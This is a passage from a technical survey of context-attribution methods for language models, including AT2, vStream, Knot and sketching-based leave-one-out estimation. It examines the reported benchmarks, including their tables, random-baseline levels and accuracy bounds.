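Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 prompts from each of six datasets, measuring the top-5 drop and the LDS:

| Sources | Target models | Test data | Generic training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini | News summaries, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | Dolly 15k, a set of general instructions |
| Reasoning trace, and context if any | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Questions about short passages (DROP), questions of opinion on world affairs | AGIEval, a set of exam-style reasoning problems |

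They trained one version of AT2 on the task of interest and another on the generic data. The two performed similarly, and both consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient-norm baseline. AT2 was about as good as per-example surrogates that used a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly.

The similarity between the two versions is useful to anyone without training data for their own task. However, Dolly's prompts, like the test tasks, consist of a short text and a request to summarize it, extract something from it or answer a question about it. Its prompts had at most 10,000 characters, and the longest test contexts, from Natural Questions, had at most 20,000. The results therefore don't show that generic coefficients work on a 200-page contract or the log of a software agent.

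The LDS also suits AT2, because it is measured on random ablations like those AT2 trains on. A high LDS shows that AT2 predicts a source's average effect when about half the other sources are missing. That effect may be far from the source's LOO score, as in the example of the engineer's birthplace.

Individual attributions can look messier than the averages suggest. In one randomly chosen HotpotQA example, Phi-3.5-mini had to say whether *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly magazines in 1998. AT2 scored about twenty sentences at a fifth of the top score or higher, and most were about unrelated magazines. They included the sentence that says *Life* appeared monthly from 1978 to 2000. The 256-ablation surrogate missed that sentence but marked the ones that describe *Strictly Slots* as a monthly founded in 1998, which AT2 missed. Averaged attention marked no sentence about either magazine.

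The researchers also used AT2 to shorten prompts. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they had the model answer from all the passages, scored the passages, and had it answer again using only the highest-scoring ones. Answer quality improved more with AT2 than with a 32-ablation surrogate or averaged attention. Scoring with AT2 adds less than one forward pass to the compute needed for the second answer. It is unclear from this comparison whether a surrogate with more ablations would match AT2, and the test used a version of AT2 trained on HotpotQA.

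### Attributing an answer to the reasoning before it

When the target is a reasoning model, the sentences of its trace can be sources too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 again matched the surrogates and beat the other two baselines. The test covers only fairly short traces, because the researchers limited the trace and answer to 4,096 tokens combined and dropped any prompt on which the model was still reasoning at the limit.

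High scores in this setting often go to sentences that the response repeats. One question asked how important it is for Copts and other religious minorities to practice their religion freely. The trace ended by saying that this contributes to social harmony, economic diversity and political stability, and the response repeated the phrase almost word for word. AT2, averaged attention and the 256-ablation surrogate all picked out that closing sentence. The attribution was correct, since the sentence surely influenced the wording of the response, but it reveals little about how the model reached its view.

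Short answers that follow a reasoning trace leave even less to attribute, because the trace usually states the answer first and the model only has to copy it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how well four models predict their own answers. With the reasoning in the prompt, the average loss on an answer token was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, a probability of at least 99.6%. Without the reasoning, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65, enough to cut a typical token's probability to less than a third. The experiment tested which attention heads a developer could safely remove, but the same problem arises with sentences when a trace states the answer more than once. AT2's tests partly avoid this by scoring full sentences of the response instead of just the final answer.

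The sentences that steer the reasoning may be quite different from those that the answer copies. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) found that a few sentences in a reasoning trace have an outsized influence on what follows, usually those where the model makes a plan or backtracks. Finding them requires scoring how much each step affects later steps, as well as the final response.

Wei and colleagues get such scores from real deletions, but they also tried a cheaper version that uses attention. It sets a step's attention weights to zero in a single layer, then sends the result through a small network to estimate the new probabilities, skipping the layers in between. They graded both versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by removing the highest-scoring steps and recording how far the log-probability of the later step fell. Higher numbers are better:

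| Model | Deleting each step | Attention in one layer | Same, after training the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 231.0 | 107.1 | 101.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 216.7 | 87.4 | 111.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | 138.6 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 166.6 | 58.3 | 56.0 |

The attention version reached at best about half the score of real deletions, even though the researchers reported results for whichever layer worked best. This result shows that access to attention weights is not enough to make a low-compute method accurate, but it doesn't test AT2, which combines all the layers and learns from real ablations.

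When a document influences the answer only through the trace, the direct attention weight from the document to the answer may be almost zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, adds up influence over all the paths from a source to the answer. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the direct weight from a document to the answer is 0.05, the weight from the document to a reasoning step is 0.6, and the weight from that step to the answer is 0.5. The indirect path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the document's total is 0.35, seven times the direct weight, which is all that AT2 would use.

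### Recomputing the weights

AT2 needs attention weights that many systems never store. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute the weights in small blocks and discard each block immediately, because storing them all would take too much memory. When a model with 80 layers of 64 heads reads a 10,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token response, it produces 25.6 billion weights from response tokens to prompt tokens, which take up 51 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Attention-based attribution* (O'Neill, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a research post from the AI hosting company Baseten, estimates the extra memory for a 70B model at roughly 10 to 50 gigabytes per request.

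AT2 can recompute the attention weights instead. It saves the hidden states, which are the inputs to each layer, while the model generates its response. It can then compute the attention between the response and the sources from these states, without repeating the rest of each layer's computation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B and one A100 GPU. Even when it had to recompute the attention weights, AT2 was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and more than eight times as fast as the backward pass that gradient methods also need. Since each ablation takes a forward pass, AT2 was at least 64 times as fast as 32 ablations. If the attention weights are already stored, AT2 only needs to compute the weighted sum.

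All of this requires access to the target model's internals, so it can't be used with models that users can reach only through an online interface.

### What attention leaves out

AT2 treats each source as if it affected the response directly and independently of the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as capturing only first-order effects. In a transformer, information also moves between the tokens of the prompt. An early layer can copy "Harlow Bridge" from sentence 1 of the bridge context into the word "It" at the start of sentence 2, and the model can then use it from there when generating the response. Hiding sentence 1 may therefore change the answer even if the response tokens have no attention weight on that sentence.

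Heads also attend to sources that support candidate answers the model doesn't give. If the candidates are 1931 and 1804, a head that looks up dates will probably attend to both sentences. In the worked example, AT2 gives the ferry sentence a positive score of 0.42, even though removing that sentence makes the response, "1931", slightly more likely. Attention weights are never negative, so a source can get a negative score only through heads with negative coefficients, and a head's coefficient is the same for every prompt. AT2 may therefore be poor at finding sources that make the response less likely.

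*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which produces signed scores. It measures how much the response's log-probability changes when the model can't see the context, then divides that change among the tokens. Each token's share is the change in its input numbers multiplied by a slope, which the method computes by working backward through the network. The shares add up to the measured change, so unlike AT2's scores they are in units of log-probability, and so is their sum over a sentence.

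DeltaTrace needs no training prompts, and it also works on models with linear attention, a design that uses less compute and doesn't produce ordinary attention weights. On the standard attention model that Liang and colleagues tested, it had the best scores on most deletion tests. It also found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text hidden in long contexts than FlashTrace, an earlier method. Someone with only a few hundred prompts to explain may be better off with a method that needs no training, even if each attribution takes longer.

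### An outside test on citations

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested AT2 on choosing which documents to cite, a task it wasn't designed for. They used three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion. Most questions came with about 20 documents, and the researchers knew which ones supported the answer. They compared AT2 with ICR, which weights all attention heads equally, and QRHead, which picks the 16 or 32 heads that best identify the relevant documents in 150 labelled examples and weights those equally.

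AT2 and QRHead beat weighting all heads equally for almost every combination of model and task, which is good independent evidence for AT2's central idea. QRHead's success suggests that much of the benefit may come from ignoring unhelpful heads, and 150 labelled examples are enough to identify those without any ablations.

Attention-based methods did worse on Qwen3 than on Llama, so learned coefficients don't remove the differences between model families. They also did worse when the evidence didn't contain the words of the answer, as with yes-or-no questions and the early steps of a chain of facts. On these benchmark tasks, a separate search model that saw both the question and the correct answer usually beat them. For the two larger Qwen3 models, the citations the models wrote themselves were even better. Attention-based methods did best on two other datasets with longer answers, one of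 questions about research papers and one of summaries of government reports, even though AT2's coefficients came from different tasks.

Reasoning tokens made the attention methods perform worse, so Buchmann and Gurevych hid the reasoning trace before computing attention. The resulting scores describe a model that answers directly from the documents, but the model had reasoned before responding.

The benchmark also measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model's output. AT2's weak results on early steps in a chain may therefore include cases where the model could produce the needed fact without the source, and a low attribution score for that source would be accurate.

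### Reading a smaller model's attention

The same idea can work with attention from a model other than the one that answers. *Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen 2.5 0.5B to choose which sentences a larger model should read. The small model processes the context and question once. For each of its 336 heads, the method records the share of the last prompt token's attention that goes to each sentence, and a logistic regression turns those shares into a score for the sentence. The regression is trained on questions that the model could answer only with the context, and its target labels come from human evidence annotations, not ablations.

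They tested it on twelve long-document tasks, cutting each context to 2,000 tokens. The figures are average scores across the tasks, for two models that read the shortened text:

| How the context was shortened | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Not shortened | 36.27 | 43.10 |
| Unweighted attention, 0.5B model | 28.72 | 33.10 |
| Learned weights, 0.5B model | 35.87 | 40.79 |
| Learned weights, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.27 | 43.05 |

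Learning the weights recovered most of what unweighted attention lost, and the small model's choices were useful to reader models many times its size. Learning them took little data. With the Qwen reader, 500 training examples gave 35.17, close to the best result of 35.87 with 3,000. Negative weights also helped, and setting them to zero lowered the average to 34.71. Several of the heads with the most negative weights attended mainly to the question or to tokens that attract attention regardless of meaning.

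Sentinel's scores don't depend on the response, however. If the target model misread the bridge context and answered "1804", the scores would be the same as if it had answered "1931". They estimate which sentences a reader needs to answer the question, so Sentinel could be used to discard text before running ablations on the target model, but it can't replace those ablations.

Baseten's system scores the response by running a separate, smaller model over the prompt and the finished text, so the hardware serving the main model doesn't have to store attention weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that averaged attention from the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 came quite close to that of the 32B version. For the 32B model, they averaged over layers 38 to 56, partly because doctors in blind comparisons found the attributions from that range the most intuitive. Like the earlier correlations across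 67 models, this comparison shows that the models attend to similar text. But two models can agree closely on averaged attention even if both averages predict ablation effects poorly, as Phi-3.5-mini's does.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same kind of features to images, using each head's average attention to a region to predict the effect of hiding that region.

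## Learned estimators for images and for models seen only from outside

AT2 belongs to an older family of methods called amortized explanation. Researchers train a model once to predict explanations, and each later explanation takes very little compute. The early methods explained models that classify photographs or tabular data. Two systems from 2026 extend the approach to cases AT2 cannot handle. vStream scores the parts of an image while a model reasons about it, and Knot scores passages for a model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

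### Training without exact scores

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trained an explainer network directly on ablations, because computing exact Shapley values on many examples for it to imitate would have taken far too much compute. It hid random subsets of each example's features, choosing subset sizes by the Kernel SHAP weights described earlier. The network was trained to make its scores for the remaining features add up to the target's output minus its output with everything hidden. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores that best meet this objective are the exact Shapley values. On tabular data, sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations to match one pass of FastSHAP. On a set of photographs, training took 146 minutes. Explaining 1,000 images then took about two seconds, against 18 hours for Kernel SHAP, so FastSHAP took less total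 time, including training, once there were more than about 135 images to explain.

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can also learn from rough estimates of the scores, provided that the errors average out to zero. Suppose four similar passages all have a true score of 2.0, and a few ablations of each give estimates of 0.5, 3.5, 1.0 and 3.0. A network trained on squared error will settle near the mean, which is 2.0, so the random noise only slows training down. If every estimate is also 0.5 too high, the network will settle near 2.5, and more data will not help. In one test, a network had to predict how much each training image contributes to a classifier's accuracy. The labels used to train it had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, while its predictions had a correlation of 0.81.

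### Scoring regions of an image

vStream, the method in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, works on vision-language models, which read images as well as text and here write a long reasoning trace before answering. It scores the image as follows:

1. A separate vision model, DINOv3, describes each patch of the image in numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar patches into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object, a block of text or the legend of a chart.
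2. For each step of the reasoning trace, vStream computes the average attention that each head pays to each region.
3. It combines these averages into the region's score using one learned weight per head, as AT2 does.

vStream also follows AT2 in training on random ablations with a correlation loss. But it averages the attention over a region's tokens, whereas AT2 sums the attention over a source's tokens. vStream therefore gives a large region and a small one the same score if their tokens receive the same average attention, even though hiding the large one removes more of the image.

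To predict the effect of an ablation, vStream uses a signed mask, which adds the scores of visible regions and subtracts those of hidden ones. Here are the results for two regions with scores of 3 and 1:

| Hidden regions | Signed sum | Sum of hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| First | −2 | 3 |
| Both | −4 | 4 |

The signed sum is always 4 minus twice the sum of the hidden scores. Since a correlation does not depend on level or scale, the signed mask adds no information to the plain sum and only reverses its direction. The estimator has to predict the fall in log-probability, which grows as more regions are hidden, so the formula taken literally would give important regions negative scores. The training code in the appendix avoids this by adding up the scores of the hidden regions.

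The model has already computed the attention weights when it finishes a reasoning step, so a background process can score that step while the model writes the next one. Scoring takes about 2 milliseconds per token, plus 45 milliseconds per image to find the regions.

Training on 2,000 examples took about 4.5 hours on one GPU, though the appendix also estimates two to four hours for 500 examples, which would imply 8 to 16 hours for 2,000. Training on 1,000 examples gave 95% of the performance of training on 10,000. Replacing the linear formula with a neural network that had 256 times as many parameters raised the share of variance explained only from 0.65 to 0.67.

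The researchers tested vStream on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.1V, MiMo-VL and Cosmos-Reason1. The tasks covered mathematics, science, documents, code and everyday photographs. These are averages over all the models and tasks:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
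| Gradients | 0.63 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| Token activation maps | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| vStream | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Relevance propagation works backward through the network, dividing the output among the inputs layer by layer. Token activation maps multiply attention by the size of the information each head passes on. vStream matches the best of these methods on both measures and takes about as long as plain attention.

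vStream's headline speed-up of up to 117 times is relative to gradients, the slowest method in the table and the least accurate of the slow ones. vStream is about 71 times faster than hiding each region in turn, which had an LDS of 0.72 and a top-5 drop of 1.02. But these speed-ups apply to scoring each token as the model writes it. Once the trace is finished, a single pass with one region hidden gives the log-probability of every token, so 50 regions take 50 passes however long the trace is. vStream therefore saves much less time for someone who can wait until the trace is finished.

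### Why random scores reach an LDS of 0.3

Random scores should have an average rank correlation of about zero with the measured effects, but here their LDS was between 0.27 and 0.34 for every combination of model and task, which is too consistent to be luck. The researchers don't explain this, but two details in the appendix could.

The training code hides a different number of regions each time and adds up their scores. If the evaluation does the same and the random scores are never negative, hiding more regions raises both the predicted and the real damage. The researchers also converted the baselines to regions by adding up each region's patch scores. If they drew the random scores patch by patch, larger regions would tend to get higher scores, and hiding a larger region probably does more damage. Either way, the "random" scores would contain information about how much of the image is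 hidden.

A simple calculation shows that the first explanation can produce a figure of this size. Suppose an image has K regions, each hidden with a probability of one half, and that m of them matter equally while the rest have no effect. If the random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between their sum and the damage is roughly

(√3 / 2) × √(m / K)

With 6 important regions out of 50, this comes to 0.30. If every region got the same score, which amounts to counting the hidden regions, the result would be slightly better, at √(6/50) ≈ 0.35.

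The ranking in the table still holds because all the methods were tested the same way, but an LDS should be compared with 0.3, the level for random scores, rather than with zero. Average attention has 58% of vStream's LDS but only about a quarter of its lead over random scores. The same adjustment makes transfer between tasks look worse. On Qwen3-VL, weights trained only on mathematics had an LDS of 0.54 on documents, against 0.70 for weights trained on documents, which is 77% of the LDS but 58% of the lead over random scores. Transfer is not always poor, since weights trained on ordinary images reached 0.67 on medical scans, about the same as relevance propagation. The top-5 drop is easier to interpret because every method hides the same number of regions, although not the same area.

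Another limit is that vStream learns only from prompts that the model answered correctly. In traces that led to a wrong answer, its predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through. The study also found that a model's reliance on the image shifts more between regions when its reasoning fails, but the researchers measured this with vStream's own scores, so some of the shifting may be estimation error.

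### Knot's view from outside

AT2 and vStream both need the target's attention weights. In *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed Knot to work without those weights. It takes only the question and the candidate texts as input, and once trained it makes no calls to the target.

The target in their experiments was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each question came with about 11 candidates, including five Wikipedia passages, sentences from the dataset's own context, and subquestions and reasoning notes that a language model had generated. To make training labels, the researchers removed up to 12 different subsets of candidates per question and had the target answer again each time:

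label = 0.4 × (fall in correctness) + 0.6 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0)

This is a coarser measurement than an LOO score, because the label is zero whenever the target still gives the same answer.

A small frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters encodes each candidate together with the question. Further layers compare the candidates with one another and add lexical features, such as a candidate's length and how many words it shares with the question. Knot then gives each candidate i a value a_ir between 0 and 1 for each of 30 latent factors. Training determines what the factors represent, but ideally each stands for one thing the answer depends on. When several candidates are removed together, Knot combines their values for factor r with a rule called noisy-OR:

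coverage of factor r = 1 − product of (1 − a_ir) over all removed candidates

Suppose two passages both give the opening date of the Harlow Bridge, with values of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor. Removing both gives a coverage of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, whereas adding the values would give 1.5. If a third passage has a value of 0.7 on a different factor, and both factors have a weight of one half, removing the two overlapping passages gives a total of 0.47, and removing the first and third gives 0.75. Knot therefore counts repeated evidence less than distinct evidence. It then converts the total into a predicted label with a curve fitted in training.

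This avoids counting the same fact twice, but it mispredicts the effect of removing real duplicates. If either passage alone is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing and removing both loses the answer, so the true effects are 0, 0 and 1. Noisy-OR gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.94. These values better fit two passages that the answer needs together, where removing either one does nearly all the damage. The final curve can correct some of this error, but it is the same for every question.

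Predicting the effects of subsets doesn't guarantee a good ranking of single candidates, so Knot also has a ranking term. This term trains a separate output to rank the candidates by the average label of all the removed subsets that contained each one. The final score is the average of this output and the noisy-OR prediction for removing the candidate alone.

These averages can be misleading. Suppose that removing sentence 2 of the bridge context gives a label of 1, removing sentences 2 and 3 gives 1, and removing sentences 3 and 4 gives 0. Sentence 3, about the ferry, gets an average of 0.5 only because it was once removed along with sentence 2, the real evidence. According to the analysis of Covert and colleagues, more data cannot remove this kind of bias.

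### How well Knot predicts removals

The main test was to predict the label for a removed subset. LOO and sampled Shapley values were competitors in this test, not the standard that Knot had to match. These are the results on a sample of 500 questions:

| Method | Target or judge calls per question | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based search ranking (BM25) | 0 | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.325 |
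| Boosted trees on lexical features | 0 | 0.274 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| LOO | 13 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.262 |
| Shapley, 4 samples | 49 | 0.273 | 0.559 | 0.569 |
| Shapley, 16 samples | 193 | 0.272 | 0.570 | 0.577 |
| Knot | 0 | 0.206 | 0.731 | 0.715 |

Knot did best on every measure, but the boosted trees also had higher correlations than scores computed from 193 calls to the target. The trees use only a few lexical features, so they probably did well because this test rewards knowing which kinds of question have high labels. The average test label was 0.71 on SQuAD and 0.65 on HotpotQA, but only about 0.2 on MedQA and TruthfulQA. Based on the reported averages, a predictor given only a question's dataset would have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.42. A trained estimator can easily learn such differences, while an LOO score describes one candidate in one prompt.

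MMLU supplied 29% of the test labels. The reported average of its labels is 0.31, but applying the label formula to the reported averages of its two parts gives 0.12, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

Users care more about the ranking of single candidates. Tong and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked candidates, or keeping only those, and rerunning the target. Knot did best among the methods that make no calls, but they treat Shapley sampling with enough samples as the upper reference.

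They also used Knot to look for unreliable answers. For each question, they ran the target without Knot's top two candidates and then with only those two, and combined the results into a risk score. In the riskiest tenth of questions, 70% of the answers were wrong, compared with 21% overall. However, the reported percentages fit a sample of 100 questions, so the riskiest tenth would be only ten questions, with seven wrong answers when ranked using Knot and six when ranked using the boosted trees. Over the whole sample, the boosted trees separated wrong answers from right ones slightly better than Knot did.

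### The target's behavior or general relevance

An estimator that reads only text might learn how a particular model behaves, or it might learn which passages would be relevant for any competent reader. One reason to suspect the second is how much Knot loses without its lexical features:

| Version | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Knot | 0.211 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
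| Without ranking term | 0.212 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Without usefulness gate | 0.224 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Without lexical features | 0.242 | 0.655 | 0.637 |
| Without latent factors | 0.244 | 0.615 | 0.604 |

The gate is a single number that scales all of a candidate's factor values up or down. The last row replaces the noisy-OR with a sum of individual scores and pairwise interactions, and it shows that the latent factors help despite their trouble with duplicates. Removing the lexical features, which carry no information about the target, increases the error by 15%. Even without them, Knot has a higher Pearson correlation than the boosted trees (0.610) on the same questions, so it has learned something beyond word overlap, though a good judge of relevance would too.

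The training data are also biased toward relevance. Many of the removed subsets were chosen because their candidates looked relevant to the question, and a filter then kept 71% of those subsets but only 22% of random pairs. Candidates that resemble the question were therefore more likely to be removed alongside real evidence, which raises their average labels. The researchers also kept only questions that the target answered correctly with all the candidates present. Knot's scores, like Sentinel's, don't depend on the response.

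Differences in models' prior knowledge had little chance to affect the labels. With no candidates in the prompt, the target answered only 0.8% of the retained MMLU test questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring counts refusals as wrong, so the target was probably declining to answer without evidence. In ordinary use, a model that knows the answer would often give it even without the passages, so the passages would matter less.

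Models seem to differ in which passages help them. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as useful to a model if adding it turned a wrong answer into a right one. Each of their four models answered better with its own useful passages than with those chosen for any other model. Part of this advantage comes from the selection itself, since a model's own passages were chosen because it had answered correctly with them. It is more telling that existing methods for judging usefulness mostly missed these differences. With these methods, models answered better with passages selected by a stronger model than with passages they had selected themselves.

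Access to the target's own weights may help an estimator capture such differences. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict whether removing part of a target's prompt, such as a hint, would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. Like Knot, these explainers read the prompt as text. But a copy of the target generally learned to predict the target better than a different model, even when that model was more capable. If only relevance mattered, the more capable model should have predicted better.

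Tong and colleagues trained and tested Knot on only one target, so their results can't show which of the two explanations is right. A researcher could test this directly by training one version of Knot for each of two targets and comparing the versions on removals that change one target's answer but not the other's. If neither version predicted its own target better than the other version did, Knot would be estimating relevance.

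## How many target-model evaluations an accuracy guarantee needs

Proxies and learned estimators have been tested but have no accuracy guarantee, so their scores on a new prompt could be far off without anyone noticing. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw and colleagues prove that an algorithm can estimate every token's LOO score to within a chosen error, using a number of target evaluations that does not depend on prompt length. The proof assumes that the target is stable, meaning that there is a limit on how sharply its output can change as tokens are removed.

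### From deletion to a dial

An ordinary ablation either keeps a token or removes it. Liaw and colleagues instead give each token a value from 0 (fully present) to 1 (hidden). Every attention head multiplies the token's weight by 1 minus this value, then rescales all its weights to sum to one. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, setting the first token's value to 0.5 halves its weight, and after rescaling each token has a weight of one third. Setting the value to 1 leaves the other two tokens with a weight of one half each.

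At 1, the model computes what it would have computed without the token, except that the later tokens keep their original positions. Deleting the text would shift them to earlier positions, so the two kinds of ablation can give slightly different scores.

The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function of all the dials. If only token i's dial moves, to a setting w, the function has a Taylor series:

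log-probability = (value for the full prompt) + a_i w + b_i w² + c_i w³ + …

Setting w to 1 hides the token, so its LOO score is −(a_i + b_i + c_i + …). *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) applies the same idea to data points. It gives each point a continuous weight and uses a Taylor series to predict how a fitted model would change without some of them.

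The first-order terms take little compute. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes in a neural network, gives a_i for every token in one forward and one backward pass. But the slope can be very misleading. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.99:

| Dial setting | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.908 | 0 |

The slope at 0 predicts that hiding the token will lower its weight by 0.01, but the weight falls by 0.99. *AtP* (2024), which estimates the effects of changing a model's internal components, likewise finds that straight-line approximations are particularly poor when attention weights are close to 0 or 1.

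Adding a second-order term can reduce the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this for internal components in models with up to 9 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that splits the change into five small steps cut the error by up to 82%. But each correction applies to only one component and takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so correcting every token of a prompt this way would take more compute than deleting each one.

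### What stability requires

With many dials, the second-order part of the series has a coefficient for every pair of tokens, the third-order part has one for every triple, and so on. To measure the size of an order, square all its coefficients, add them up and take the square root. The proof needs the sizes to shrink at least this fast:

size of order r ≤ α / 4^r

Here α depends on the model, the prompt and the response. If α is 1, the second-order part is at most 1/16 and the third-order part is at most 1/64. The general definition also allows bases other than 4, each with its own α. The algorithm's error is at most ε × α, where the user chooses ε.

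The condition comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which uses it to predict how a model would behave if some of its training examples had been left out. Gunn notes that the condition is considerably stronger than smoothness. For example, suppose 10,000 tokens each have a second-order coefficient of 0.05 and never interact. Deleting any one token has little effect, but the size of the second order is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, so α must be at least 80. The number of evaluations stays the same as the prompt gets longer, but the guarantee weakens if α grows.

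Sharp attention is a more serious problem. If a head gives a token a share p of its attention, each coefficient in the series for that weight is p times the one before. In the example above, the coefficients shrink by only 1% per order, and any share above a quarter violates the proof's condition. This calculation covers only a single attention weight, and later layers may dampen its influence on the response. But a head that looks up the answer in one place concentrates its attention there, so we can't assume stability in a retrieval task.

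### How the algorithm works

1. Compute the log-probability of the response and all the first-order terms exactly.
2. Draw a random number for each token. Compute how all the slopes change when the dials move together in proportion to these numbers. This gives a noisy estimate of every token's higher-order terms.
3. Repeat with m sets of random numbers. For each token and order, drop the most extreme estimates and average the rest.
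4. Use the same runs to estimate how uncertain each token's total is, and ablate the K most uncertain tokens exactly.
5. For every other token, add up the estimated terms.

A small example shows why step 2 works. Suppose three sources have second-order coefficients of −1.0, −0.2 and 0, with interaction coefficients of 0.4 between sources 1 and 2, 0.1 between sources 1 and 3, and 0 between sources 2 and 3. Let the random numbers be signs, s_1, s_2 and s_3, each +1 or −1. The change in source 1's slope, halved and multiplied by s_1, is

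s_1 × (−1.0 s_1 + 0.4 s_2 + 0.1 s_3) = −1.0 + 0.4 s_1 s_2 + 0.1 s_1 s_3

The first part is the coefficient we want. The rest is noise, which is as often positive as negative:

| Signs | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| +, +, − | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| +, −, + | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| +, −, − | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Each run produces an estimate for all three sources at once, and would do so for 10,000. Random signs fail at the third order because the square of a sign is always 1, so some of the noise no longer averages out. The algorithm therefore uses random complex numbers, whose squares average zero.

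*Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) describes *Taylor-mode* differentiation, which computes the first K derivatives along a direction in one run. The computation required grows with K² or K log K, whereas it grows exponentially with K if ordinary differentiation is repeated.

Gunn's original method differentiates only the final output, so each run gives one number per order, which all the tokens must share. Adapted to prompts, the method would need on the order of log(n)/ε² runs for n tokens. Liaw and colleagues instead differentiate the slopes, which gives each token its own number and reduces the noise.

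Exact ablation provides the rest of the reduction in evaluations. When α is 1, stability implies that the tokens' squared uncertainties sum to at most 1/16. At most K tokens can therefore have an uncertainty above 1/(4√K), and the algorithm ablates those. Averaging m runs divides the uncertainty of the other tokens by √m, to at most 1/(4√(mK)). Setting both m and K to 1/ε makes this bound ε/4. For ε = 0.01, that takes 100 runs and 100 ablations, whereas runs alone would need 10,000 for the same precision. This simplified count omits several factors in the full proof.

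### The size of the bound

The full result is that the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or to the number of tokens, if that is smaller. Leaving out constants, the formula gives about 15 for ε = 0.1 and 215 for ε = 0.01. On a typical HotpotQA prompt, that leaves little room to improve on the 42 passes of sentence-level LOO, but the potential saving on the 1,250 passes of token-level LOO is much larger.

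With the constants used in the proof, however, ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success require more than 110,000 evaluations. For any prompt with fewer tokens than that, the algorithm as proved would delete each token in turn. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, since the proof is meant to establish the rate of growth.

Each evaluation also takes more compute than a plain forward pass. It needs a backward pass, complex numbers at least double the work, and each additional order adds another set of numbers to carry through the network. The method also requires access to the target model's weights.

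The guarantee bounds the error in the scores by ε times α. The stability condition requires α to be at least three times the largest LOO score. In the bridge example, sentence 2 has a score of 4.50, so α is at least 13.5, and the error bound is at least 1.35 for ε = 0.1 and 0.135 for ε = 0.01. Even the second bound is larger than sentence 1's score of 0.12. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is most useful for finding the few sources with large effects.

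### Why fewer evaluations cannot suffice

Liaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate. They consider functions with only second-order terms, whose coefficients form a square table of random numbers. The LOO values are the table's diagonal entries. Each evaluation reveals only certain weighted sums of the entries, so when the table is much wider than the number of evaluations, at least half the diagonal entries remain partly random. The √log factor arises because an algorithm has to get all of them right, and the largest of many random errors is noticeably bigger than a typical one.

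The two bounds match only in how fast they grow as ε shrinks. With the constants from the proofs, at ε = 0.01 the lower bound is less than one evaluation and the upper bound is more than 110,000. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. Its proof uses functions in which every pair of tokens interacts at random, whereas in most real prompts only a handful of sources seem to matter.

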